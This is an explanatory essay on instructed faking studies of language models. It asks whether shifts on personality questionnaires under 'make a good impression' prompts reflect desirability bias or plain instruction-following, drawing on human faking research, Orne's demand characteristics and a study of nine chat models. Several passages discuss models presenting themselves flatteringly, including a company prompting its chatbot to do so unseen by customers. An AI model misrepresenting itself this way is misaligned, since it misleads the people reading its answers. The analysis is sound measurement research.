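# Instruction-following as a confound in instructed faking studies of language models

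## What an instructed faking study measures, and the objection to it

In an instructed faking study, a respondent fills in the same questionnaire twice, once under an instruction to answer honestly and once under an instruction to make as good an impression as possible. Psychologists run these studies on people, often to find out how far job applicants could distort their results on an employer's personality test. Researchers have recently begun to run them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They tend to interpret the gap between the two sets of answers as a measure of social desirability bias, which is how far a model describes itself as better than it is. But developers train chat models to follow instructions, so the gap may partly reflect the model following the instruction to make a good impression.

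### From two answers to a score

One public-domain personality inventory includes the statement "Get chores done right away". Respondents rate how well it describes them on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Psychologists call this the Likert format, in which each statement gets its own rating. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave models the instruction "to present yourself as you really are" in the honest condition and asked for "the best possible light" in the fake-good condition. Both wordings come from a 1997 experiment on people by the psychologist Adrian Furnham.

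Suppose a model rates the chores statement 4 under the honest instruction and 7 under the fake-good one. Its instructed shift on that statement is 7 − 4 = 3 points. Some researchers add a fake-bad condition, in which the respondent tries to look as bad as possible, or an uninstructed condition, with no request to be honest or to fake.

A single statement is a poor measure, so researchers combine responses to many statements into scores for broader traits. These are usually the Big Five, a standard division of human personality into five dimensions.

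| Trait | What a high scorer is like | A statement that counts towards it | The end that looks good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | considerate, trusting | "Respect others" | high |
| Conscientiousness | orderly, diligent | "Get chores done right away" | high |
| Extraversion | sociable, talkative | "Make friends easily" | high |
| Openness to experience | curious, imaginative | "Enjoy hearing new ideas" | high |
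| Neuroticism | anxious, easily upset | "Worry about things" | low |

The last column is a rule of thumb. "Don't talk a lot" counts against extraversion, but it is rated 4.98 on the 1-to-9 desirability scale that Okada and colleagues used to build their inventory, which is almost exactly neutral. Desirability also depends on the situation. Frick (2021) points out in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* that statements about agreeableness are more desirable in applicants for a nursing job than in applicants for a management job.

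Because a low score is the attractive one for neuroticism, the subtraction needs a sign. For respondent *i* and trait *t*, write *H* for the honest score and *F* for the fake-good score. The instructed shift is then

$$\Delta_{i,t} = g_t\,(F_{i,t} - H_{i,t}),$$

where $g_t$ is −1 for neuroticism and +1 for the other four traits. A neuroticism score that falls from 5 to 2 gives a shift of +3, and a positive number always means movement towards the desirable end.

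Okada and colleagues then divide the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts to get an effect size, which depends on both the size of the shifts and their uniformity. If five respondents shift by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points, the average is 1 and the effect size is about 6.3. If they shift by −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, the average is still 1 but the effect size is about 0.63. Respondents who all react to an instruction in the same way can therefore produce a very large effect size from a modest change in their ratings, which matters when the respondents are characters that a single model plays in turn.

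### What the score is supposed to stand for

Desirability bias is a tendency to describe oneself as better than one is, by the standards of one's society, when nobody has asked for it. Psychologists usually call it "socially desirable responding". A flattering answer doesn't prove bias, because some people do get their chores done right away. Questionnaires designed to detect the bias have the same problem, since they count a respondent's attractive but unlikely claims, and for a few respondents those claims are true. *Socially Desirable Responding*, an overview from the psychologist Delroy Paulhus's lab, acknowledges that measures of the bias still confound the style of answering with the content of the answers.

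Paulhus divides the bias by whether the respondent is aware of it. In impression management, respondents knowingly give an overly favorable answer to influence whoever will read it. In self-deceptive enhancement, they believe the answer. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* lists a sample item for each from Paulhus's questionnaire. "I am a completely rational person" targets self-deceptive enhancement, and "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke" targets impression management, presumably because respondents trying to look good would deny it.

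Paulhus and Vazire, in *The Self-Report Method*, class faking and lying as impression management. They also distinguish a response set from a response style. A response set is limited to one situation, as when an applicant who badly wants a particular job exaggerates on that test. A response style shows up across different questionnaires and over time.

These distinctions limit what a fake-good instruction can bring out. An experimenter can ask respondents for impression management but can hardly ask them to be sincerely mistaken. Any self-deceptive enhancement also affects the honest score, so subtracting that score from the faked one tends to cancel it. The instruction also creates a response set that lasts for one questionnaire, whereas desirability bias is a tendency and so closer to a response style.

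### Knowledge, compliance and tendency

What a chat model's answers to a questionnaire mean depends partly on how the model was trained. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing. At that stage it can continue a job application or a villain's monologue, but it has no consistent character. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and on judgments about which of several responses is better. The model learns to treat a prompt as a request to carry out, and it acquires a default character, a helpful assistant that speaks in the first person and avoids giving offence. The character a model speaks as is its persona, which may be the default assistant or someone the prompt describes, such as a shy accountant or a ship's captain. When a questionnaire addresses "you", the model answers as one of these personas.

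The model's move from 4 to 7 on the chores statement could reflect knowledge of what people find desirable. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can tell that people admire promptness and look down on shirking. Researchers can test for this knowledge without any self-description by asking the model how desirable each statement would be in an adult, which is how Okada and colleagues obtained their desirability ratings. A model needs this knowledge to move its answers reliably in the right direction, but it could have the knowledge and fake well without any inclination to fake. Frick builds a similar idea into a statistical model of human faking on questionnaires where people rank statements. When a person in that model fakes, the probability of each ranking depends on how desirable it looks and not on the person's own traits.

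Compliance is following an instruction because it was given. The same disposition leads a model to answer in French or keep a summary under a hundred words on request, and it has no special connection with self-praise.

The remaining possibility is desirability bias itself, a tendency to present oneself in a flattering way without being asked. Only this one would show up in an ordinary conversation where nobody had mentioned making a good impression.

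A shift can misleadingly mix instruction-following with desirability bias. Suppose the accurate answer to the chores statement is 4 for each of two models. One does not flatter itself but follows instructions perfectly, so it answers 4 when told to be honest and 7 when told to impress, a shift of 3. The other flatters itself constantly and answers 6 and 7 under the same instructions, a shift of 1. Anyone who read the shift as a measure of desirability bias would rank the two models in the wrong order.

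### Two objections

The compliance objection is that a fake-good prompt instructs the model to choose the answers that look best, and developers train models to follow instructions. Any model that understands the prompt, knows what people admire and complies will produce a positive shift, even if it has no tendency to flatter itself, so the shift cannot be evidence of that tendency. If a model told to look as bad as possible rated the chores statement 1, hardly anyone would conclude that it has a hidden urge to run itself down. Most people would say that it followed the prompt. Inferring self-flattery from a response to a fake-good prompt is the same kind of reasoning, and it seems more natural only because many people already suspect models of self-flattery.

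Psychologists have long worried about demand characteristics, the cues from which a participant guesses what an experimenter expects. In an instructed faking study, the experimenter states the expectation in the prompt rather than leaving it to be guessed.

Okada and colleagues defend the design by arguing that they hold the questionnaire and the persona constant and vary only the instruction, so the difference should mainly isolate desirability-driven variation. They call the fake-good condition a controlled stress test. They are right about the experimental control, which rules out many other explanations, such as a change in the wording of the items. But it does not rule out compliance, because the instruction is the one thing that varies. "Desirability-driven" is also ambiguous. Desirability certainly determines which answers the model picks under the fake-good instruction, but it may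 have nothing to do with why the model sets out to pick flattering answers.

The baseline objection concerns the honest condition, against which the faked answers are compared. An honest answer matches what the respondent believes to be the facts. A person who considers the chores statement can think of last weekend's dishes, but for many items on a human personality inventory there may be no fact about a language model for an honest answer to match. If so, the instruction to be honest cannot lead the model back to its true opinion of itself. It can instead prompt the model to write as a candid person or a candid assistant would, which is another role. On this view, the instructed shift is the difference between two performances, neither of which is the model's real self-description.

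In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) support part of this objection. They argue that questionnaires for people presuppose introspection, stable internal states and consistent answering, and that language models do not meet these conditions. However, the objection does not depend on inconsistent answers. A model could return the same "honest" profile a thousand times, as an actor can repeat a performance every night, without the profile being a report on anything.

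Some prompts make the difficulty explicit. Okada and colleagues begin theirs by describing an invented person's traits and telling the model to answer as that person would, and then instruct it to be honest. An honest answer is therefore one that matches the description. This is worth measuring, and researchers can check it because they wrote the description, but "as you really are" then refers to the invented person rather than the model. When the prompt assigns no character, the model answers as its default assistant character. Developers shaped that character to be helpful and inoffensive, so its "honest" self-description could be flattering even without an instruction to fake.

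The two objections are independent. Someone could accept that a model has real dispositions and that its honest answers describe them accurately, but still hold that its fake-good answers show only obedience. Someone could also find a model that inflates its answers without being told to, and still doubt that there was a true level to inflate.

### Whether obeying an order to fake is faking

Psychologists do not agree on a definition of faking, but Frick reports a consensus that it is motivated behaviour and distinguishes it from unintentional distortions such as self-deceptive enhancement. Röhner, Degro and colleagues (2025), in *A Registered Report to Disentangle the Effects of Frame of Reference*, describe it as intentional, goal-directed and meant to create a false impression. They note that faking models typically require a motive, the ability to fake and an opportunity. Laboratory researchers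 generally take ability and opportunity for granted and try to supply the motive, for instance by asking participants to imagine applying for their dream job. Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler (2025), in *Faking in Self‐Report Personality Scales*, quote a definition in which faking helps a person "to achieve personal goals".

A participant who fakes on request does not clearly meet these standards, and researchers who study lying have debated a similar case for years. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* notes that deception is commonly defined as a voluntary act and questions whether experiments that order people to lie resemble deception outside the laboratory. In *Deceptively simple*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) report the blunter criticism that such participants are not lying but "merely following instructions". The experimenter who reads the answers also ordered the participants to lie, so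 nobody is deceived.

Wright and colleagues have two replies. First, experiments that let people choose when to lie have their own problems, because participants tell fewer lies and may lie only about matters they feel confident about. Second, people outside the laboratory do not always choose to lie either, since a job, a family role or a social obligation may require a lie they would rather not tell.

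The reply about roles applies fairly well to language models. A company can tell its chatbot to present itself favourably, in a prompt that customers reading its answers never see. This is a good reason to run an instructed faking study, which measures how far such an instruction can change a model's self-description, whether or not the change counts as faking. The reply gives much less support to the inference that the model has a desirability bias. An employee who lies because the job requires it shows an ability to lie and some obedience, but colleagues would need other evidence to conclude that the employee is inclined to lie. With human participants, the instruction at least stands in for motives that people are known to have, such as wanting a job. Before treating it the same way for a language model, researchers would have to show that the model has a comparable motive.

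## What instructed faking has shown about people

Psychologists faced the compliance problem long before anyone gave a language model a personality questionnaire. When they told volunteers to answer as an ideal job applicant would, scores rose sharply. This did not show how much scores rise when people have a reason to impress but have not been told to, which proved harder to determine.

### People told to fake

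Several later researchers use as a benchmark a 1999 meta-analysis by Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones, which pooled the results of experiments comparing faked answers with honest ones. Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021), in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, report its averages for within-subject experiments, in which the same people answered under both instructions. Faking raised scores by 0.47 standard deviations on agreeableness, 0.54 on extraversion, 0.76 on openness, 0.89 on conscientiousness and 0.93 on emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.89 moves someone from the middle of the honest group to above about 81 percent of it.

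Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, give the same figures except for openness, which they put at 0.73. They also report between-subject experiments, in which one group answered honestly and a different group faked, and the rises ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. The samples were not large, and the conscientiousness figure of 0.89 comes from 723 people. Martínez and Salgado also list a later collection of 607 people in experimental settings, whose conscientiousness scores rose by only 0.13.

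These are standard deviations of people's scores, a measure of how much people differ from one another. Okada and colleagues' effect size for language models divides by the standard deviation of the shifts instead. If scores are equally spread under both instructions, and *r* is the correlation between honest and faked scores, then

$$d_{\text{shift}} = \frac{d_{\text{score}}}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}.$$

In their own experiment, Huber and colleagues found an average *r* of only 0.32 on rating scales, so the divisor is about 1.17 and the two effect sizes are close. With an *r* of 0.95, the divisor would be about 0.32, and the same rise would look three times as large. Anyone comparing a model's score with a human benchmark therefore needs to know which effect size the benchmark uses.

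The low correlation also means that people's honest scores poorly predicted their faked scores. The instruction to fake changed some people's scores more than others, and the questionnaire was then largely measuring something different from what it had measured before.

### Applicants with a job at stake

*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 studies that compared real job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher by 0.11 standard deviations on extraversion, 0.13 on openness, 0.44 on emotional stability and 0.45 on conscientiousness. These differences are smaller than the ones Viswesvaran and Ones found in people told to fake. They also varied by job. For some jobs, such as sales, the ranking of traits by size of difference changed substantially, which suggests that applicants exaggerate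 the traits they think the employer wants.

Huber and colleagues quote higher numbers from the same work, 0.13 for extraversion and 0.52 for conscientiousness, which are probably corrected for unreliability. Random error in a questionnaire spreads scores out, which makes any difference look smaller in standard deviations. Meta-analysts often undo this by dividing by the square root of the test's reliability. Reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no error), and a value of 0.75 would turn 0.45 into 0.52 and 0.11 into 0.13. Martínez and Salgado list the 1999 figures as uncorrected differences, so the lower numbers from Birkeland and colleagues are the right comparison.

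One weakness of comparing applicants with other people is that the two groups may really differ. Huber and colleagues mention selection, attrition and the possibility that applicants take the test more seriously. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, avoided some of these problems by pooling 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with little at stake. People scored moderately higher as applicants. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) puts the rise at 0.44 for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness, without stating whether these figures are corrected. The rise was larger when the application came first, perhaps because people who have already answered honestly are reluctant to contradict themselves.

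| Comparison | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Told to fake, same people under both instructions | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Real applicants, same people with high and low stakes | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Told to fake, separate groups | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Real applicants against non-applicants | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Instructed faking can be compared fairly with real faking only between studies of the same design. In studies that tested the same people twice, conscientiousness scores rose about one and a half times as much under instructions to fake as in a real job application, and extraversion scores rose only slightly more. In studies that compared separate groups, the two conscientiousness shifts were fairly close, but the extraversion shift was nearly six times as large under instruction. The instructed shift was larger in all four comparisons, but the ratio varied too much for a single constant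 to convert instructed shifts into real ones.

Whether instructed faking produces a larger difference than that between job applicants and non-applicants depends on which studies one pools. Martínez and Salgado report average differences between applicants and non-applicants of 0.30 from Birkeland and colleagues, 0.53 from a meta-analysis by Hooper and 0.70 from one by Salgado. The last figure equals the average they give for people told to fake in within-subject experiments.

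Martínez and Salgado nevertheless suggest that faking effects may be "in part, a laboratory phenomenon". Their own data are from forced-choice questionnaires, in which respondents choose between statements of similar desirability instead of rating each one. The results for emotional stability fit their suggestion well, since scores rose by 0.32 in within-subject experiments while real applicants scored 0.10 lower than the comparison group. Conscientiousness hardly fits it, with effects of 0.40 in the within-subject experiments and 0.35 among applicants. Since nearly every employer wants conscientiousness, laboratory experiments seem to exaggerate mostly the faking that applicants have little reason to do. This interpretation is based on forced-choice results, however, and may not apply to ratings.

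### An order and an incentive in the same experiment

Huber and colleagues directly compared telling people to fake with giving them a reason to fake. They recruited American workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 652 who passed attention checks. Some answered a questionnaire twice, once honestly and once while pretending to apply for a job, when they were told to respond as an ideal employee would. Others were not told to fake. They read that a second part of the study needed people with traits that employers want, that those who qualified could win one of ten $10 bonuses, and that false answers could disqualify them.

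On rating scales, the instruction to fake raised scores by an average of 0.81 standard deviations across 15 traits, while the incentive raised them by 0.13. On forced-choice versions of the questionnaire, the instruction raised scores by less than 0.3 standard deviations and the incentive by less than 0.1.

Huber and colleagues acknowledge that a small chance of ten dollars, with a warning attached, is a weak temptation. A real job would tempt people more. Still, the participants given the incentive came from the same pool as those who faked so well on request, and they left most of that ability unused. *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?* raises the same puzzle about real applicants. It points out that faking an ordinary personality test seems rather simple, and that researchers have paid little attention to why applicants don't do more of it.

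Huber and colleagues distinguish what fakers could do in theory, which studies show by instructing people to fake, from how much distortion typically happens, which researchers estimate by comparing applicants with non-applicants. Results from instructed faking are useful to an employer worried about the worst case, but they are a poor estimate of the average applicant's honesty.

### How many applicants fake

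Averages don't show whether most applicants exaggerate a little or a few exaggerate a lot. Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, later asked job applicants to retake their application test honestly. Between 30 and 50 percent had scored higher as applicants. The range is wide because it depends on how big a change counts as faking. Scores drift a little between any two sittings, and a stricter cutoff gives a lower percentage.

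In *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection*, published the same year, Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007) studied a much larger group and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that faking is not a significant problem in real hiring. They followed 5,266 applicants who were rejected, reapplied for the same job six months later and took the same test again. No more than 5.2 percent improved on any scale, even though rejection presumably gave them a good reason to fake harder the second time. Scores were as likely to fall as to rise, and only three applicants changed on all five scales by more than the margin of error.

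The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. An applicant might give an honest rating of 4 but answer 6 whenever a job is at stake. Griffith and colleagues would compare the 6 with the honest 4 and find a rise of 2, while Hogan and colleagues would compare the 6s from two applications and find no change. Both of Hogan and colleagues' tests were real applications, so they had no honest baseline and could not have detected a steady exaggeration. According to Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, Hogan and colleagues summed up their view as "all faking all the time", meaning that people always present themselves as they want others to see them, not that they answer honestly.

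Personality test scores also sometimes change between applications. Hausknecht (2010), in *Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects*, studied candidates for supervisory jobs at a large service company, 357 of whom went through the process again. Those who had failed changed their answers, with shifts of 0.40 to 0.60 on some traits, while those who had passed mostly repeated their earlier profile. He also cites a study by Landers and colleagues of 470 managers seeking promotion, whose scores shifted by 0.72 to 1.17. The data from Hogan and colleagues showed no shift greater than 0.10.

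Hausknecht's explanation is that candidates inside a company know more about how the test affects the decision, can get feedback on their scores and can ask coworkers for tips. Hogan and colleagues had studied outsiders applying for customer service work. Tett and Simonet relay another suggestion, that the personality test carried little weight in that hiring process and the applicants put their effort into other tests. Under either explanation, how much people fake depends on what they know and what they stand to gain, and a laboratory instruction sets both artificially.

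On balance, the evidence supports Griffith and colleagues' narrow claim that many applicants fake. But Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in their review *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, still call for larger samples and more studies that test real applicants twice.

### Orne and the good subject

Experimenters can get people to do much more than flatter themselves. The psychiatrist Martin Orne wanted to test whether a hypnotist has more control over a person than an ordinary experimenter does, so he needed a task that people who were not hypnotized would refuse or soon abandon. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) reports that he and his coworkers could not find one.

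One task was to add up neighboring numbers on sheets of random digits. Each sheet took 224 additions, and the pile held about 2,000 sheets. The experimenter took away the participant's watch, promised to come back eventually, and gave up after five and a half hours. Orne's group then made the task plainly pointless by having participants pick up a card after each sheet. Every card told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next one. People still went on for several hours with little sign of hostility, and when asked afterwards, they explained the task as an endurance test or something similar.

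In another demonstration, experimenters asked acquaintances to do five push-ups. Those who had first been asked for a favor typically answered "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically answered "Where?"

These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, so they can't establish how common such obedience is. They do show why Orne's original plan failed, since he could not credit hypnosis with making people obey if people who were awake obeyed just as readily. The compliance objection to instructed faking studies has the same form.

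Orne thought that participants want the experiment to succeed. They hope it will contribute to science, try to be a "good subject", and ask afterwards whether they ruined it. So they look for the hypothesis and tend to behave in a way that supports it. Orne called the cues that reveal the hypothesis "demand characteristics", and he included campus rumors, the wording of the recruitment notice, the laboratory itself and the procedure. A within-subject faking experiment gives the same test twice with something in between, and Orne remarked that in such a design even the dullest student can tell that the scores are supposed to change.

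He thought participants do much of this role-playing without noticing, so he didn't see it as simple conscious obedience. He also suspected that cues work best when they aren't obvious, since participants who fully realize what the experimenter expects may try especially hard to be honest. Telling participants to fake removes that scruple, because cooperating then means answering dishonestly.

Cues can produce an effect even when the supposed cause is absent. Researchers had reported that people deprived of sights and sounds suffer psychological disturbances. Orne's group put people in a well-lit room for four hours with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, but also gave them release forms and a red panic button. A control group spent four hours in the same room without the button and was told it was only a control group. Of 14 measures, 13 differed in the direction expected from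 sensory deprivation, and the overall difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.001).

### Simulators as a comparison group

Since every experiment has demand characteristics, Orne looked for ways to estimate their effect. In his best-known method, one experimenter tells people who cannot be hypnotized to pretend that they are hypnotized. A second experimenter, who doesn't know who is pretending, then tests them alongside people under hypnosis. Orne later called the pretenders quasi-controls. They are never hypnotized, and they have to work out from the available cues how a hypnotized person would behave.

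The simulators were good enough to deceive trained hypnotists. When they behave just like the hypnotized group, the cues alone could explain the behavior. Orne was careful to say "could", because a perfect imitation doesn't prove that the hypnotized people were imitating anything, only that the experiment can't rule it out.

In Orne's terms, people who pretend to be job applicants are simulators, and real applicants are the group they imitate. Together, the meta-analyses of the two groups provide a rough version of his comparison. The simulators overshoot, by a lot on some traits and a little on others, so a pretended motive reproduces a real one only loosely. Finding this out required data from real applicants. A study of language models with only fake-good and honest conditions lacks a comparable group against which to check its simulators.

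### Where models resemble Orne's volunteers

Chat models closely resemble Orne's volunteers in their compliance. The volunteers carried out odd requests without asking what they were for, and developers train chat models to do much the same. Tett and Simonet describe a kind of faking they call reactive responding, in which applicants answer each item as the organization would like, without considering what is true of themselves. Respondents told to answer as an ideal employee would are being told to do exactly this, and they can do it perfectly without having a self-image to distort.

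The parallel between people and language models weakens once the instruction to fake is removed. People who fake for an experimenter also have lives outside the laboratory, where they need an income and want particular jobs, and researchers can observe them there. They also remember how they have behaved, so they can draw on those memories to answer honestly. Some dispute this last point. Tett and Simonet report the view of Robert Hogan and others that there is no reliably known self against which to check a person's answers, only the person's reputation among others. But applicants have something to gain by impressing an employer whichever view is right.

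It is disputed whether a language model has anything comparable. Popa and colleagues deny that models have the stable internal states that questionnaires for people presuppose. One could reply that developers train models partly on human judgments of their responses, which might leave a lasting bias towards answers that people approve of, even when the models aren't told to impress. Such a bias would be a tendency in the sense that matters here, even if it is nothing like wanting a job.

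## Language models told to look good

Okada and colleagues ran an instructed faking study on nine chat models. Unlike psychologists who study people, they had written the respondents' personalities themselves, so they could check the honest answers against a key. They also gave the questionnaire in a second format designed to make faking difficult, and their main result compares the two formats.

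### Fifty invented respondents

The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite from Google, and Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. Each played the same 50 personas. For each persona, the researchers drew a random score on each Big Five trait from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The traits are correlated in people, so the researchers built in correlations from a meta-analysis. Conscientious personas, for instance, tended to be agreeable (a correlation of 0.43) and calm (−0.43 with neuroticism).

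They then turned each number into a sentence of adjectives, using words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to show how far the persona was from the average. The model saw only these five sentences, and the numbers served as the answer key.

Under each of Furnham's two instructions, each persona rated 60 statements in Likert format and compared the same statements in 30 pairs, giving 180 answers per persona and 9,000 per model. The researchers shuffled the items for each persona but kept the order the same under both instructions, so item order cannot explain a change in the answers.

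### From answers to trait scores

Okada and colleagues scored the questionnaire using item response theory, a family of statistical models, instead of averaging the ratings for each trait. These models, which are also used to score large educational tests such as the SAT, treat a trait as a hidden quantity and each answer as evidence about it.

For ratings, the statistical model describes each statement by how strongly the answers depend on the trait and by a series of thresholds. Each threshold is the trait level above which a rating of at least 2, at least 3 and so on becomes more likely than not. Suppose the chores statement has a strength of 1 and a threshold of 1 for a rating of at least 6. A persona of average conscientiousness, at 0, then has a 27 percent chance of giving at least a 6, while a persona at 2 has a 73 percent chance.

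The computer searches for trait scores and statement properties that would together make the answers likely, starting from the assumption that most respondents are near the average. A 7 therefore raises a score only a little if almost everyone endorses the statement, and more if few do.

Comparisons need a different calculation because choosing one statement over another shows only which describes the respondent better. If a researcher only counted the choices, every gain for one trait would be a loss for another, and all respondents would have the same total. The statistical model avoids this by assuming that each statement has a hidden appeal to each respondent, which depends on the respondent's traits, and by treating each choice as evidence of the difference in appeal between the two statements.

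For each format, the researchers scored all nine chat models under both instructions on one scale. A score of 1 should then mean the same for an honest Claude persona as for a faking GPT-5 persona, if the statements work the same way under both instructions.

### The shift in ratings

When told to impress, all nine models shifted on average towards the desirable end of all five traits in Likert format. Okada and colleagues recommend avoiding a format if its effect size is above 0.5, and most of the models showed larger effects than that in Likert format.

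To improve on all five traits, the models had to raise their ratings of flattering statements and lower those of unflattering ones. Raising every rating would have made them score as less extraverted and more neurotic, because seven of the 12 extraversion statements describe an unsociable person and seven of the 12 neuroticism statements describe an anxious one.

The unanimous result is less informative about bias than it may appear. One model plays all 50 personas and is given the same instruction each time, so a large effect size shows mainly that the instruction changes that model's answers consistently. The agreement among the nine models is also unsurprising, since their developers trained all of them to follow instructions.

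Okada and colleagues describe the shifts in ratings as comparable in size to those of people told to fake. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) provides their human benchmark. It pooled studies that used comparable questionnaires in both formats. When people faked, their scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations on single-statement ratings, and by 0.99 on the traits desirable in the situation.

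The comparison is rough, partly because studies of people often use a different measure of effect size. The human figures also combine many questionnaires and settings, whereas the language models all answered one questionnaire. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that a firm comparison would require people to take the same questionnaire, scored the same way.

### Knowledge of what people admire

Okada and colleagues separately tested how well two of the models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could predict what people admire. Each model rated how desirable every statement would be in an adult, on a scale from 1 to 9, and repeated this 30 times with the statements in a new order. The researchers then averaged the 60 ratings of each statement. The two models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.99.

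Agreement between the two models doesn't show that their ratings match human opinion, so the researchers had both models rate 100 adjectives from a published list that people had already rated for social desirability. Each model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages. The check is slightly indirect because it used single adjectives instead of the questionnaire's sentences, but a correlation that high leaves little doubt that the models can predict what people approve of.

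Nobody asked the models to describe themselves in this exercise, so the 0.95 is evidence of knowledge, not bias. The result also weakens the case for interpreting the instructed shift as bias, because the models' extensive knowledge of desirability and the instruction to impress are enough to explain the shift. With little such knowledge, their accurate faking would have needed another explanation, perhaps a tendency towards attractive answers left over from training.

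### Pairs with nothing to choose between them

The second format also used the desirability ratings. A computer program searched for 30 pairs of statements about different traits, making the gap in desirability within each pair as small as possible. It paired "Get chores done right away" with "Make friends easily" (both rated 8.07), and "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) with "Dislike myself" (1.02). The largest gap was 0.18 points. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate), with 4 for "about the same".

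With these matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller, and many were close to zero. Every model's overall shift fell, typically to below 0.5. Okada and colleagues consider effects of up to 0.2 negligible and advise caution between 0.2 and 0.5. They report that some models still had a noticeable shift.

The models that had shifted most on ratings showed the largest reduction. This adds little, because the models with the largest initial shifts must drop the most if every model ends up near zero.

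Matched pairs recovered the assigned personalities less well than ratings did. The researchers measured recovery by correlating the scores from the honest condition with the numbers in the answer key. They call a correlation of at least 0.70 strong and one between 0.50 and 0.70 acceptable. Correlations were often higher with ratings, but most models stayed above 0.50 with pairs. At a correlation of 0.50, the assigned traits account for only a quarter of the variation in the estimated scores. Okada and colleagues point out that the pairs may have been at a disadvantage, since each persona gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

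The choice of pairs probably also contributed to the loss. In all 30 pairs, both statements describe the attractive ends of their traits or both describe the unattractive ends. Take a pair of attractive statements, and count each trait so that higher is better. If θ is the persona's level on a trait and *a* is the strength of a statement's link to it, the preference for the right-hand statement depends on

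$$\eta = \frac{a_R\theta_R - a_L\theta_L}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If both traits improve by the same amount δ, this changes by only $(a_R - a_L)\,\delta/\sqrt{2}$. With strengths of 1.1 and 1.0 and an improvement of 2, the change is about 0.14, while the corresponding quantity for a single rating would change by about 2. The matched pairs can therefore show that a persona is more conscientious than sociable, but they can hardly distinguish a persona that is very good on all five traits from one that is very bad on all five.

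The questionnaire's design thus partly explains the small shifts. Its pairs will largely fail to show a roughly equal rise in all five traits, whether the cause is an instruction to look good, a strong desirability bias, or a real improvement in the persona's character.

### What compliance predicts

Suppose a language model has no tendency to flatter itself and simply does what its prompts ask. If told to look good, it can rate both the chores statement and the friends statement 7. When it has to choose between them, the instruction doesn't help because the two are equally flattering, so it has to rely on something else, such as the persona description it also used in the honest condition. Compliance alone would therefore produce what Okada and colleagues found, a large shift on ratings and a small one on matched pairs.

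Desirability bias predicts the same result, because it also depends on one statement being more attractive than the other. The success of the matched pairs therefore cannot show whether desirability bias or instruction-following shifted the ratings.

The small shifts with matched pairs suggest that the models mostly responded to the order by choosing generally desirable answers, rather than by adopting a new character with its own strengths. A model playing a star salesman, for example, would have preferred making friends to doing chores, and its extraversion score would have risen even with matched pairs.

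Models could also have answered "about the same" to every pair when told to impress. The personas' traits average roughly zero by design, so the average score would barely shift even though the assigned personalities had disappeared from the answers. The recovery correlations that Okada and colleagues plot against the shifts come from the honest condition, so they can't show whether this happened. The same correlation in the fake-good condition would help, because it would stay near its honest level if the models relied on the persona's description and fall towards zero if they answered "about the same" throughout.

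People told to fake still raise their scores on forced-choice tests. In Speer and colleagues' meta-analysis, faking raised people's forced-choice scores by 0.41 standard deviations, more than half the rise on rating scales, and by 0.61 on the traits that the situation favored. *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* reports that participants answering as an ideal job applicant changed their scores as much on forced-choice questions as on ordinary ones, although the researchers had followed best practice in writing the forced-choice questions.

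Many of the models' shifts on matched pairs were smaller than these, but this does not yet show that language models are worse fakers than people. Okada and colleagues note that the human studies did not always control for desirability. A job also gives applicants a reason to choose between two equally desirable statements. Someone applying to sell cars, for example, has good reason to choose making friends over doing chores. Furnham's instruction to make a good impression names no audience, so it gives no such reason.

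Desirability matching can also be useful when models are not told to fake. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, asked six models how well statements described their nature as an AI. The models rated some statements individually and ranked others in groups of three with similar desirability. In both formats, the models appeared conscientious and agreeable, with low neuroticism. Extraversion was low to moderate in the ratings and much lower in the rankings. Li and colleagues suggest that the models overstated their sociability in the ratings because of social patterns in their training text.

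That would be closer to desirability bias, since nobody had told the models to impress. But the result could also come from the scoring. A trait gained a point if the model ranked its positively worded statement first and lost a point if the model ranked that statement last. Extraversion could therefore have fallen simply because the models thought being diligent described an AI better than enjoying parties. The matching was also looser than in Okada and colleagues' inventory, with gaps of up to two points on a ten-point scale.

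### What the researchers claim to measure

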